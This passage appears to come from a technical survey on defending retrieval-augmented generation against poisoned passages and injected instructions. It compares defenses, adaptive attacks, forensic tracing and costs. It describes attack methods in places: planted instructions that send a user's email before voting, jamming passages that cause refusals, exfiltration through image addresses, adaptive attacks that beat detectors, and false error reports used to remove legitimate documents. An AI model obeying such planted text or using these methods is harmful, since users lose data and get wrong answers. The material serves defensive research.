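MetaSecAlign reduced the success rate of injected instructions by nearly two thirds, but reduced the success rate of false statements by only about a quarter. The gap was widest on FEVER, a set of factual claims to verify, where the success rate fell from 97% to 23% for instructions and only from 28% to 21% for false statements.

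The training explains most of this, because it teaches the model to ignore requests in the data, and a false paragraph on Mount Fuji's record height contains no request. Training the model to distrust the content of retrieved passages as well would defeat the purpose of retrieval.

MetaSecAlign cut the success rate of false statements on SciFact from 48% to 23%, but it is less clear why. One possible reason is that PoisonedRAG passages begin with a copy of the question, which the model may treat as a second request and ignore along with the text after it. If so, an attacker could regain some of the lost success by leaving the question out.

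A refusal-inducing passage can work in either way. It may order the model to refuse, or it may just state that no reliable information exists. Shafran and colleagues tested StruQ and SecAlign on 20 queries with three kinds of refusal. The averages for Llama 3 8B were:

| Planted passage | No defense | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to refuse | 53% | 12% | 7% |
| Text optimized to cause a refusal | 35% | 35% | 7% |

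StruQ stopped most of the instructions but none of the optimized text. SecAlign worked against both, although Shafran and colleagues warn that it may also make a model ignore legitimate instructions. They didn't test either defense against passages written by a language model to discourage an answer, most of which contained no instruction. Without a defense, such passages jammed between 1% and 53% of queries, depending on the model, the corpus and the type of refusal.

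Defenses that compare passages or reason about them can handle this kind of text well. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, similar passages jammed 87% of queries on an undefended system, 11% with RobustRAG, 1% with Astute RAG and none with InstructRAG. A passage with no answer is easy to discount when another passage has one. RobustRAG drops every "I don't know" response before it counts, so a single blocking passage can do little more than displace one clean passage.

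### When the defense itself refuses

Most studies count a refusal as a failed attack, so a defense can reach a low attack success rate by refusing to answer. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*, the defense at the answering stage met the study's target for attack success mostly by refusing, and it lowered clean accuracy by 58 to 74 points. With the retrieval defense alone, 2.3% of attacks succeeded, and the system answered every poisoned query and got 86% right. With all the layers on, attack success fell to zero, but the system answered only 20% of the queries and got 17% right, which would satisfy an attacker who wanted to jam it.

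A defense can also cause the error it is meant to prevent. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared the answers to each query with and without an attack, and with and without a defense. Some defenses led the model to give the attacker's answer on queries where the undefended system had not. A single success rate combines these new failures with the attacks that the defense stopped.

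### Actions before the vote

Isolation and voting limit how far one passage can change the answer, but not what the model does while reading that passage. Suppose a developer gives an assistant access to email and runs RobustRAG on ten passages, each in its own call. Nine passages produce the answer "Everest." The tenth contains an instruction to forward the user's latest messages to an outside address. If the call that reads it can send email, the messages are sent before the vote starts. The system still answers "Everest," and nothing in the answer shows that the messages were sent.

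RobustRAG's certificate doesn't cover this case because it only sets a lower bound on the quality of the final response. Isolation may even make an unwanted action more likely, since the model receives the instruction without nine harmless passages around it. Voting can correct a wrong answer from one call, but it can't undo an email that the call has already sent. If a well-trained model follows such an instruction 2% of the time, and the passage appears in 1,000 users' results, about 20 of them lose their messages even if all 1,000 get the right answer.

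This argument follows from how the designs work, not from an experiment on isolated reading. But Zhang and colleagues found that planted text could make agents that use retrieval call a specific tool. The agents they tested look up similar past tasks in a memory and use the stored solutions as a guide. PoisonedRAG needed few changes to work on these agents.

The remedy is to withhold tools and private data from the model calls that read passages. The developer also has to consider actions that the model doesn't take directly. For example, if the chat window loads images automatically and an answer includes an image address containing the user's data, the window will send that data to the image's host.

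### Instructions aimed at the aggregation step

An injected instruction can also target the step that combines the answers. Suppose a model answers the question separately from each of ten passages, and a second model summarizes the ten answers. A planted passage could make the first model return an instruction to ignore the other nine answers, in place of its own answer. The second model reads that instruction in its prompt, so an attacker who controls only one of the ten passages may control the summary.

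RobustRAG's keyword method mostly avoids this. It gives the final model only the words that enough answers share, in alphabetical order, so a sentence is unlikely to survive intact. Counting votes with ordinary code avoids it completely, because the code doesn't follow instructions in the text it counts. Methods that put text from several passages into one final prompt, including Astute RAG, TrustRAG and ReliabilityRAG, remain exposed at that step.

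A developer can reduce the risk by accepting only a short value in a fixed form from each call, such as a name, a date or "no answer." This works for factual questions but not for long explanations, which require each call to return free text.

### Adaptive tests

Most of the results above come from fixed attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defenses against attackers who adapted to each one. Some target jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content for themselves, and the others target prompt injection. Most of the defenses had reported attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

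| Defense | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | as low as 1% | over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| PromptGuard and two other detectors | not given here | over 90% |
| PIGuard (detector) | not given here | 71% |

Nasr and colleagues found that StruQ failed in every case they tried, and attackers also got past DataSentinel. In a competition with more than 500 participants, people broke every defense they faced. The researchers still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, but found that stacking several didn't solve the problem.

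These rates come from stronger attackers than many RAG systems will face. The attackers had large computing budgets and could see how the system responded to each attempt. Someone who plants a web page can query a public search tool in the same way, but usually can't query a company's internal assistant. Many of the tests also involved agents carrying out office tasks, so they don't directly measure how often a planted passage would change an answer.

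*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites another study in which adaptive attacks got past all eight injection defenses tested. The benchmark includes one attacker who gets up to ten rounds of feedback and another who gets none and reuses pages built against a different agent. The second is closer to someone who publishes a page and waits for an agent to read it.

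Retrieval defenses can fail under adaptive attack too. When Jin and colleagues reworded the planted passages to make them less alike, average attack success against CleanBase was 20%. When the attacker knew the whole system and optimized the passages to be dissimilar, the average was 37.3%, almost the same as the 38.7% with no defense. RobustRAG's certificates hold against adaptive attackers, but only for the certified queries and for a limited number of planted passages. Keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions doesn't depend on recognizing the attack, so rewording the instruction gains the attacker little.

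### Combining them in a system that only answers

Combining defenses of different kinds can help. With CleanBase alone, injected instructions succeeded 6.3% of the time and PoisonedRAG 8.3%. Adding MetaSecAlign lowered these rates to 4.5% and 7.2%, with no loss of answer quality on average. The gain was small because CleanBase had already removed most of the planted passages. For a system that has no tools, a reasonable order is:

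1. Check sources and strip hidden text before indexing. This happens once per document and removes instructions that a human reviewer can't see.
2. After retrieval, run an injection classifier and a passage filter, and delete what they flag. The system should then answer from the remaining passages. If it refused the whole query, an attacker could jam any question by planting an obvious attack. The classifier needs a low false-positive rate on the operator's own documents, and published filter results may not carry over to passages written differently.
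3. Mark each remaining passage as untrusted, and have a model trained to ignore embedded instructions read it in a separate call. Training reduces the number of calls that the attacker controls, and isolation keeps each of those calls from affecting the others.
4. Combine the answers in program code, so that no instruction can reach the step that decides.
5. Weigh the winning answer against source trust and the model's parametric knowledge. This comes last because a false statement repeated in most of the passages can pass every earlier step.

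Questions that need facts from several passages don't fit steps 3 and 4 well. If the developer puts those passages in one prompt, the filters and the model's training are the main protection against an injected instruction.

### Combining them in a system that also acts

A system with tools needs the same protection for its facts, but it has to settle what it may do before it reads anything:

1. Plan the actions from the user's request alone, so that no passage can add one.
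2. Read passages in calls that have no tools and no private data, and accept only values of the expected type from them. An instruction that takes over one of these calls can then produce a wrong value but can't act.
3. Apply the filtering, voting and knowledge checks above to those values. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight to the country with the highest mountain. A planted passage on Fuji could send the user to Japan without containing any instruction, and the plan would look correct at every step.
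4. Before each action, check where its values came from, and ask the user to confirm anything costly or irreversible. This is the last point at which anyone can stop a mistake that got through the vote.

For some requests, an agent can't make a complete plan in advance. If an employee asks it to follow the steps in the company's setup guide, the plan has to come from a retrieved document. The operator can limit such requests to guides that a second person has approved, and give the agent only the tools that the setup needs.

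## Tracing a wrong answer to its source and removing it

Some poisoned passages will get past every defense, and the operator may first hear of one when a user reports a wrong answer. In the refund example, a customer might complain that the company's assistant promised 180 days to return a product when the real policy allows 30. The operator then has to find the text that caused the error, remove every copy of it and look for other text from the same attacker.

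### Preserving the evidence

The operator needs a record of the text the model received when it produced the answer, because the same search may return different passages a week later. RAGCharacter, a tracing system described in *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026), logs the ranked list of passages with their identifiers, the exact text that went into the prompt, each passage's position in the prompt, the full prompt, and the answer. The operator should also record the index version and copy the index before changing anything.

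These logs contain users' questions and sometimes confidential documents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that some systems cannot lawfully or safely keep complete records. Those systems can log references to the text and keep the text itself in a separate store with its own access rules.

A wrong answer may come from the model's training rather than the retrieved documents. To check, the operator can ask the model the same question without any passages. If it gives the same wrong answer, the error probably comes from training. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) found that this test recognized 97% of errors that occurred without an attack. The paper doesn't report how often the test mistakes a real attack for a training error, which could happen if the model's own guess matches the planted answer.

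### Removing one passage at a time

The simplest way to find the responsible passage is leave-one-out attribution. The operator removes each passage in turn and measures how far the probability of the reported answer O falls:

sᵢ = p(O | all passages) − p(O | all passages except i)

The table shows made-up probabilities of the answer "180 days" with ten retrieved passages.

| Text in the prompt | One planted passage | Five planted passages |
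|---|---|---|
| All ten passages | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| All except one planted passage | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| All except one clean passage | 0.96 | 0.99 |

A single planted passage scores 0.93 and is easy to identify. When five passages make the same false claim, each scores only 0.01, because when one is removed, the other four still lead the model to the same answer. ZKIP, which removes passages in the same way while answering, has the same weakness.

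In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) tested leave-one-out on Natural Questions, with 50 retrieved passages and five planted PoisonedRAG passages per question. Only 24% of the passages it ranked in the top five were planted. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out with less computation, but it missed between 33% and 52% of the planted passages when Zhang and colleagues tested it against nine attacks.

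### Testing groups of passages

Removing all five planted passages would change the answer, but the operator doesn't know which five to remove. There are 252 ways to choose five passages from ten, and about 2.1 million ways to choose five from 50.

Testing each passage alone takes one model call per passage. In the same test on Natural Questions, 87% of the passages it picked were planted. The method often fails when the false answer depends on two passages together. Wang and colleagues planted one passage that attributed a false claim to an entertainment magazine and another that contained an instruction to answer from that magazine. Single-passage testing found 36% of these passages.

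Shapley values work both when any one of several passages can produce the wrong answer and when it takes a combination. The method adds the passages to an empty prompt one at a time in a random order, records how much each one raises the probability of the reported answer, and averages the results over many orders. If any of five planted passages is enough to produce the answer, the first one added raises the probability from about 0 to 1 and the others add nothing. Each comes first in a fifth of the orders, so each scores 0.2, while the clean passages score zero. If the answer requires two planted passages together, the probability rises only when the second is added. Each is the second in half of the orders, so each scores 0.5.

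TracLLM reduces the number of model calls by searching in groups. To find five passages, it divides the retrieved text into eight groups and computes a Shapley value for each. It then keeps the five highest-scoring groups, splits each in half and repeats until each group contains one passage. It also averages only the largest 20% of each group's contributions, so that orders in which another copy of the text came first don't lower the score. The table gives the approximate number of model calls, with 20 random orders for the two Shapley methods.

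| Passages | Leave-one-out | Every group of five | Shapley | TracLLM's group search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 2.1 million | 1,000 | up to 760 |
| 800 | 800 | 2.7 trillion | 16,000 | up to 1,560 |

The full system also combines these scores with those from leave-one-out and single-passage testing. On Natural Questions, 89% of the passages it picked were planted, and it found 91% of the two-part attack's passages. It took 144 seconds per answer, while single-passage testing took two. With only ten passages, the group search saves no calls.

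With three planted passages per question, deleting the five passages TracLLM flagged reduced attack success on Natural Questions from 50% to 7%, close to the 5% measured without an attack. But at least two of those five weren't planted, so an operator should check flagged passages before deleting them.

### RAGForensics

These methods examine only the passages that the model read, so they miss planted passages ranked just below them. RAGForensics, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, keeps searching:

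1. Retrieve the k closest passages to the reported question.
2. Give a language model the question, the reported answer and one passage at a time. Ask whether the passage tries to induce that answer, whether or not the answer is correct.
3. Set aside every passage that gets a "yes," and retrieve again without them.
4. Stop once k different passages have received a "no."

If an attacker planted seven passages and k is 5, the first round might flag five and the second might flag the other two. The third round would then return only clean passages.

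The tests covered both forms of PoisonedRAG and an injected instruction, with 50 reported errors for each attack on each of three datasets. The miss rate was at most 3.2% and the false-positive rate at most 2.7%. When attackers added a sentence claiming that the passage would lead to the correct answer, the miss rate was at most 2.3%.

### RAGOrigin

Largely the same team later built RAGOrigin, the system in *Who Taught the Lie?* It chooses how far to search by testing what the model answers:

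1. Rank the corpus by similarity to the question and divide it into segments of k passages.
2. Have the model answer from each segment in turn. Stop when half of the segments tested so far do not produce the reported answer.
3. Give each passage in those segments three scores: its similarity to the question, how well a small language model can predict the question from the passage, and how probable the passage makes the reported answer.
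4. Put the three scores on a common scale and average them.
5. Use k-means to divide the passages into two groups, and flag the group with the higher average.

If ten planted passages fill the first two five-passage segments, the search stops after the fourth segment, having scored 20 passages. When Zhang and colleagues limited the method to the top five passages, it missed 48% of PoisonedRAG's passages on Natural Questions. One likely reason is that k-means always splits the passages into two groups, so when all five are planted, the method labels some of them as clean.

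Zhang and colleagues tested 15 attacks. The table shows results for five of them on Natural Questions, with RAGForensics first and RAGOrigin second in each cell.

| Attack | Miss rate | False-positive rate | Attack success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, copied question | 0% / 0% | 5% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| Injected instruction | 0% / 0% | 4% / 2% | 0% / 0% |
| Jamming | 61% / 0% | 0% / 1% | 68% / 0% |
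| Phantom | 79% / 0% | 2% / 0% | 90% / 0% |
| AgentPoison | 80% / 0% | 2% / 0% | 93% / 0% |

RAGForensics did badly against the three attacks that cause refusals. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to instructions in the planted passages that mislead the judging model. RAGOrigin computes probabilities instead of relying on a model's verdict, and its false-positive rate stayed at or below 3% across the five main datasets. Each trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors. RAGOrigin also worked when the team added ten relevant passages per question after the wrong answer but before the trace, though they didn't test deleting passages.

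These rates probably overstate how well either method would find other kinds of poison. Kumar and Sahaym report that both evaluations used poisoned passages containing the target question, including all 500 they checked for RAGOrigin. Two of RAGOrigin's three scores measure how well a passage matches the question, so a copied question raises both. Rewording the user's question barely affected the results, but that test left the copied question in the poisoned passages.

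### Deleting every copy

The operator first has to decide how much to delete. If an attacker changed one number in a long policy, removing the whole passage also removes accurate text. RAGCharacter looks for the shortest stretch of text responsible for the wrong answer by masking passages, then sentences, then phrases, and having the model answer again each time. By default, it masks one stretch per round for up to three rounds, so it can't mask all the copies if the same false claim appears five times. If a clean earlier version exists, restoring it is safer than editing the text by hand.

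Correcting a source document doesn't update the data the system has already built from it. A revoked policy stays in the search results until someone rebuilds the index, as in Eric's refund experiment. Saved answers, caches, replicas and backups can also hold old copies.

An AI agent that read the false policy may also have saved "refunds are available for 180 days" as a note in its memory, then included that in a summary. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) reports a test in which a memory system wrote 967 memories of its own from 2,795 conversation turns. It also reports that one version of mem0, a popular memory tool, copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table.

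*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) compared ways of deleting such information. Deleting only the original record left as much of the information in the summaries as deleting nothing. Three methods left no trace: rewriting the summaries from cleaned records, deleting them, and replacing them with a marker showing that something was removed.

All three require knowing which summaries came from which records. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that many systems lose this information when they summarize. Recording a document's origin at ingestion helps only if the system attaches that information to everything it derives from the document. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) counts the sources supporting each derived item and deletes the item when none are left. That rule isn't enough for poisoning, because a summary of two legitimate documents and one planted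 one would be kept, along with the false claim. The operator should rewrite such a summary from the legitimate documents.

### Checking that it is gone

A correct answer doesn't prove that the deletion worked, since the model may have drawn on a better passage or its own knowledge while the planted text was still in the prompt. *MemCut* (2026) tested the deletion of private facts from assistants' memory. In one system, deleting the message that disclosed a fact reduced correct answers from over 90% to under 61%, but across all the systems tested, 85% to 99% of the facts were still recoverable from what remained. A single planted claim may be easier to erase, because people mention private facts in many conversations.

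The operator can check each place where the text could remain:

1. Confirm that the source's current version is the approved one.
2. Search the live index and every replica for the document's identifier, its hash and distinctive phrases from it.
3. Clear saved answers and cached prompts, then ask the reported question again in several wordings. Inspect the retrieved passages and the full prompt as well as the answer.
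4. Search summaries and agent memory for the false claim, and ask about it indirectly in a new session. A question about a purchase made 60 days ago might reveal a 180-day policy that a direct question doesn't.
5. Restore a backup in a test system and confirm that the deletion is applied again before anyone can search it.
6. Repeat the search after the next scheduled crawl, since the planted page may still be online.

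If the wrong answer persists after the flagged passages are removed, RAGForensics treats this as a sign that there was no attack. But the trace may instead have missed a planted passage.

### Looking for related documents

Tracing one reported answer finds only the passages behind that answer. The same attacker may have planted other passages, about warranties or delivery times for example, that nobody has reported yet. The operator should review everything from the same account, domain or data delivery, along with near-copies from other sources. The operator can also test the system with the questions those documents seem designed to answer.

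Deleting everything from the source could do more harm than the attack. If someone hacked a trusted employee's account on Tuesday, documents from before Tuesday are probably sound. The operator can quarantine later ones until someone reviews them. The operator should also find out how the attacker got in, or the attacker will replace the deleted documents with new poisoned ones.

### When the report is the attack

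An attacker can also report a true answer as wrong so that the operator removes the legitimate documents behind it. Kumar and Sahaym list this among attackers' possible goals, along with lowering trust in legitimate sources. RAGForensics, RAGOrigin and RAGCharacter all assume that users report honestly.

Suppose the assistant correctly says "30 days," and an attacker reports this as an error. RAGForensics checks only whether a passage leads to the reported answer, so it flags the official policy and every other page that agrees with it. RAGOrigin always flags at least one passage, because k-means always makes two groups. If the attacker has also planted a 180-day policy that used to rank too low to matter, that policy may become the best match once the flagged passages are removed.

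Asking the model the same question without passages would filter out some of these reports. If someone reported "Mount Everest" as wrong, the model would give the same answer from memory, and the operator would not start a trace. But the model can't answer a question about a company's refund policy from memory, so the check doesn't work for the private or recent facts that people use RAG to find.

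Zhang and colleagues recommend human review. The reviewer should first establish whether the reported answer is wrong, by asking the policy's owner or consulting a source outside the corpus. The number of reports is poor evidence that an answer is wrong, because one person can submit them from many accounts. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes a detector that doesn't need to know the suspected answer, so a false report can't lead it to flag a legitimate document.

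Even when reports are honest, some clean passages will be removed. With five planted and five clean passages in each trace, a false-positive rate of 3% would remove about 15 clean passages per 100 reports. Quarantine makes these mistakes reversible, but if it is automatic, an attacker could file a false report to suppress a clean document for as long as the review takes. For an official refund policy, the operator can leave the document in place and send customers who ask about refunds to a member of staff until the review is finished. A source's trust weight should change only after a reviewer confirms the poisoning. Otherwise, a false report would also count against the source's other documents.

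## Choosing defenses and counting their cost

Tracing a poisoned answer takes staff time, so operators have good reason to prevent attacks. But a defense runs on every query, including the great majority that aren't attacked, where it can reduce accuracy, delay the response and raise computing costs.

### Clean accuracy

Measurements of how a defense affects clean accuracy are hard to compare across studies. Xiang and colleagues found that RobustRAG's keyword method raised Mistral 7B's clean accuracy on RealtimeQA from 69% to 71%. When Shen and colleagues tested the same method with Mistral 7B on RealtimeQA, accuracy fell from 64% to 56%. One difference is that Xiang and colleagues counted a response as correct if it contained the reference answer, while Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o judge it. Each comparison below therefore uses figures from a single study.

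The table shows Shen and colleagues' results for GPT-4o-mini with ten passages and no attack.

| Defense | RealtimeQA | Natural Questions | Biographies (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 66.6% | 81.0 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 66.0% | 80.1 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 71% | 60.4% | 61.2 |
| InstructRAG | 68% | 54.8% | 61.9 |
| Astute RAG | 60% | 59.0% | 59.1 |

ReliabilityRAG lost a point or less because the model still reads the selected passages in full. RobustRAG lost about six points on short answers and 20 on biographies, which the model had to write from a list of keywords. ReliabilityRAG sometimes improved accuracy. With Mistral 7B, it raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 56.2% to 60.0%, probably because it drops irrelevant passages that distract a weaker model.

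Average scores can hide the types of question that a defense no longer handles. RobustRAG, for example, does badly on questions that need facts from several passages. ReliabilityRAG has trouble with questions that have several valid answers, because it keeps one consistent set of passages and drops the rest. Shen and colleagues suggest detecting such cases and presenting each view, but have not built this.

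How much a filter lowers accuracy depends on what the clean passages look like. *GuardRAG* describes a filter that groups similar passages and deletes the most suspicious group of three or more. It keeps one passage from each set of near-identical copies, so adding copies left clean accuracy at 90%. But when clean passages paraphrased each other, the filter deleted 35.6% of them, and accuracy fell to 72%. *CamoDocs* (2026) measured how much performance drops when passages that copy the user's question are removed. The drop was negligible on Natural Questions and HotpotQA and about 2.5 to 3.3 points on MS-MARCO.

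Checking documents against an approved list seems to reduce accuracy very little, if at all. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*, a hash manifest left clean accuracy unchanged on one retrieval path, although the test could not rule out a loss of up to 4.6 points. The check can't change the order of approved passages because they all get the same trust score. The study found no loss even when a legitimate document was missing from the manifest, possibly because the graph descriptions, which the filter didn't cover, still contained the document's content.

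### Larger groups and a weaker guarantee

In Xiang and colleagues' tests, RobustRAG's decoding method lowered Mistral 7B's clean accuracy on RealtimeQA by 7 points. Giving the model three passages per call instead of one removed that loss but lowered certified accuracy.

Ten passages in groups of three make four groups, the last with a single passage. One planted passage spoils one of the four groups' answers. Two planted passages in different groups spoil two, which leaves too few clean answers to guarantee that the correct one wins. With one passage per group, the correct answer can be guaranteed to win against up to four planted passages, provided that the other six all support it. Larger groups therefore make sense only for an operator who expects no more than one planted passage.

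### Time and model calls

With ten passages, RobustRAG's keyword method makes ten separate calls and one final call. It doesn't take 11 times as long, because each separate call reads only one passage. Xiang and colleagues timed Mistral 7B on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor:

| Task | Ordinary RAG | Keywords | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, one worked example in the prompt | 0.44 s | 1.22 s (2.77×) | 0.51 s (1.16×) |
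| RealtimeQA, four worked examples | 0.46 s | 1.68 s (3.65×) | 1.32 s (2.87×) |
| Biographies, one worked example | 7.69 s | 14.90 s (1.94×) | 9.62 s (1.25×) |

RobustRAG takes a simple vote on multiple-choice questions, and took 1.63 times as long as ordinary RAG to answer them. Every separate call repeats the worked examples that show the model how to answer. To avoid this repetition, Xiang and colleagues suggest training the model so that it doesn't need the examples, or processing the shared text only once.

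In tests by Shen and colleagues, also with Mistral 7B on an A100, ReliabilityRAG raised the median time from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds with ten passages. Producing the separate answers took 0.27 seconds, checking them for contradictions took 0.03, and finding the largest consistent set took less than 0.001. With 50 passages, the sampling version raised the time from 0.25 to 1.32 seconds. A smaller model could produce the separate answers faster, but Shen and colleagues did not test whether it would catch as many attacks.

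Other defenses range from GuardRAG and RAGDefender, which add no calls to the answering model, to Kumar and colleagues' ZKIP, which makes six calls instead of one with five passages.

Kumar and Sahaym timed several filters on a desktop processor with no graphics card:

| Filter | Average time per query | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| DRS | 0.4 ms | Measuring shifts in stored vectors |
| Duplicate filter | 0.4 ms | Comparing hashes and vectors |
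| RAGDefender | 19 ms | Clustering and counting words |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 125 ms | Clustering and comparing wording |
| RAGuard (Cheng and colleagues) | 487 ms | Scoring half-passages with a language model |
| Perplexity | 503 ms | Scoring passages with GPT-2 |
| ReliabilityRAG's contradiction filter | 7,258 ms | Comparing pairs with a contradiction model |

The contradiction filter took over seven seconds here, while the contradiction check took 0.03 seconds on Shen and colleagues' A100 graphics processor. The implementations may differ in other ways, but the faster figure is not a reliable estimate for an operator without a graphics processor.

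### Newer models, long contexts and repeated searches

Most of these drawbacks were measured on small or older models, and they can vary with the model. On MS-MARCO, Quan and colleagues' filter, RAGSentinel, lowered Llama 3.1 8B's clean accuracy by 14 points but did not lower Mistral 7B's.

Isolation could require much more computation with models that reason at length before answering. RobustRAG's separate calls need little computation partly because each answer is short. If a model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning per call, ten calls produce 10,000. Long documents are a problem for contradiction models, which developers usually train on pairs of sentences. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that these models may struggle to compare texts of several paragraphs.

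Delays and filtering errors add up for agents that search repeatedly. An extra 0.44 seconds per search becomes 4.4 seconds over ten searches. If a filter removes an essential passage in 3% of searches, an agent that needs all ten searches to succeed will lose at least one such passage 26% of the time. The agent may search again and find a substitute, in which case the error leads to more searches rather than a wrong answer.

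Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, measured the drawbacks of a simple defense on newer models: a prompt that warns about poisoned pages. They gave ten models 120 shopping queries and a search tool covering about 72,000 real web pages and 770 planted ones that promoted invented brands. They ran each model with a standard prompt and with the warning. The table shows results for four of the models, without and with the warning. The first column covers the most elaborate planted pages, which included false ratings, certifications and user feedback. It counts only runs in which the model saw a fake brand. The other columns are averages over three types of planted page.

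| Model | Recommended a fake brand | Tool calls per query | Tokens per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.6% → 33.3% | 6.0 → 8.4 | 23,300 → 35,400 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.8% → 42.9% | 11.8 → 14.9 | 28,900 → 37,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.9% → 18.8% | 10.8 → 12.7 | 35,100 → 42,200 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 65.1% → 46.8% | 6.8 → 7.5 | 30,700 → 36,100 |

Across all ten models, the warning added an average of 1.82 tool calls and 24.5% more tokens per query. GPT-5.6 Sol used 28% more tokens and gained very little protection, while Kimi K3 used 20% more and recommended fake brands about half as often. The warning made answers given under attack slightly less useful for all ten models. With no planted pages, it had no consistent effect on usefulness, which fell for five models, rose for four and stayed the same for one.

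### When a defense pays for itself

Suppose a defense lowers clean accuracy by 3 points and reduces attack success from 80% to 10%. Let f be the share of queries under attack, H the harm from one successful attack, and L the harm from one lost correct answer. Ignoring computing costs, the defense is worth having if

f × 0.70 × H > (1 − f) × 0.03 × L

The two sides are equal when f = 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.70 × H/L).

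| Harm of a successful attack, in lost correct answers (H/L) | Break-even attack frequency |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 query in 24 |
| 10 | 1 query in 234 |
| 100 | 1 query in about 2,300 |
| 1,000 | 1 query in about 23,000 |

If a system receives 100,000 queries and 100 of them are under attack, the defense stops 70 attacks and loses about 3,000 correct answers, or about 43 for each attack stopped. That could be worthwhile for questions about drug doses but not for film trivia. How the answers are lost also matters, since a refusal usually does less harm than a wrong answer.

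Computing costs raise the attack rate at which a defense breaks even. Suppose a successful attack costs $100, a lost answer 10 cents, and the extra computing 0.2 cents per query. The ratio of harms is 1,000, and the defense pays for itself only if at least one query in 14,000 is under attack. Without the computing cost, the threshold would be one in 23,000.

The protection may also be weaker than the original tests suggest. Yang and colleagues found that their P³A attack succeeded 69.2% of the time against RobustRAG and 48.0% against TrustRAG. If the defense in the example reduced attack success only from 80% to 69%, the break-even frequency at a ratio of 100 would rise from one query in 2,300 to one in 368.

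The 3-point loss is uncertain too. If a defense spoils eight answers and corrects five in a test of 100 questions, the net loss is 3 points, give or take about 7. With 2,000 questions and the same proportions, the margin of error falls to about 1.6 points. Operators can run a test of that size on their own questions. They usually have no good estimate of how often attackers will target them, but they can still judge whether the break-even frequency is plausible.

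### An internal policy assistant

Suppose an assistant answers employees' questions from policies that only named staff can write.

1. **Add an approved-document manifest first.** Index only versions that a second person has approved, and run the check before building summaries or graph descriptions. This blocks unapproved text at almost no measured cost in accuracy.
2. Put each employee's access rights in the search query, so that restricted documents never enter the ranking.
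3. Remove old versions from the index when a new one takes effect. An outdated policy still has a valid approval, so the manifest alone won't exclude it.
4. Give the model all the retrieved passages in one prompt, since a rule and its exceptions may be in different documents. Use a model trained to ignore embedded instructions, and give it no tools.

The operator should leave out isolation and voting. Often only one document covers a question, so no other documents can outvote a planted passage. Processing passages in separate calls would also prevent the model from combining a rule with an exception found in another passage.

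The share of prompt text that doesn't trace back to a current manifest entry should be zero, and it is the figure to monitor. In the LightRAG study, this check would have exposed the unregistered text that arrived through graph descriptions.

### A public web-search assistant

Here anyone can write a page, but the search engine supplies a ranking, and most questions have several independent sources.

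1. **Add a contradiction filter that uses search rank first**, such as ReliabilityRAG. It fits a setting where an attacker controls only a few results, and it kept nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's clean accuracy, including on long answers.
2. Before filtering, count pages with the same owner or the same press release as one source. Keep one copy so that a widely reprinted news story stays in the results.
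3. If only one site supports the answer, search again with different wording. If no other source turns up, tell the user that the answer comes from a single site. This matters most for data voids, where a contradiction filter has nothing to compare the planted page with.
4. For product recommendations, show which sites support each option. These questions have no single correct answer, so the filter may remove honest opinions, but they are also a likely target for attackers.
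5. If the assistant searches repeatedly, test a warning prompt on the model that will run it. Bi and colleagues' results differ too much between models to assume that it will help.

The operator should not use an allow-list of domains, because it would exclude many of the small sites that people use web search to find. The operator should monitor the share of answers in each subject that rely on a single site. A sudden rise in one subject could mean that good sources have dropped out of the results or that someone is filling a gap with planted pages.

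### A medical reference tool

A wrong dose can do far more harm than a missing answer, so this operator can accept a larger drop in accuracy when there is no attack, as well as slower responses.

1. **Add an allow-list of publishers first**, such as drug regulators and the bodies that issue clinical guidelines. Record each document's version and remove withdrawn ones. The tool will have no answer to some questions, but its users can consult other references.
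2. For short facts such as a maximum dose, have the model read each source separately, then compare the values in program code. If they differ, show each value with its source and date. A majority vote could select an outdated dose that several older documents repeat.
3. For questions that combine facts, such as a dose for a patient with kidney disease, put the relevant passages in one prompt and link every statement in the answer to its source.
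4. If no approved source answers the question, say so. The model's memory may contain an old recommendation, and the user would have no document to check it against.

The operator should leave out filters that delete groups of similar passages, because medical guidelines often restate each other's recommendations. GuardRAG's accuracy fell from 90% to 72% in this situation.

The operator should monitor the share of the tool's answers that are wrong, using a random sample that clinicians check. If they find no errors in 300 answers, the operator can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%. A random sample will probably miss an attack on one rarely asked question, so the operator should also run a fixed set of questions about high-risk drugs every day and have a clinician review any answer that changes.
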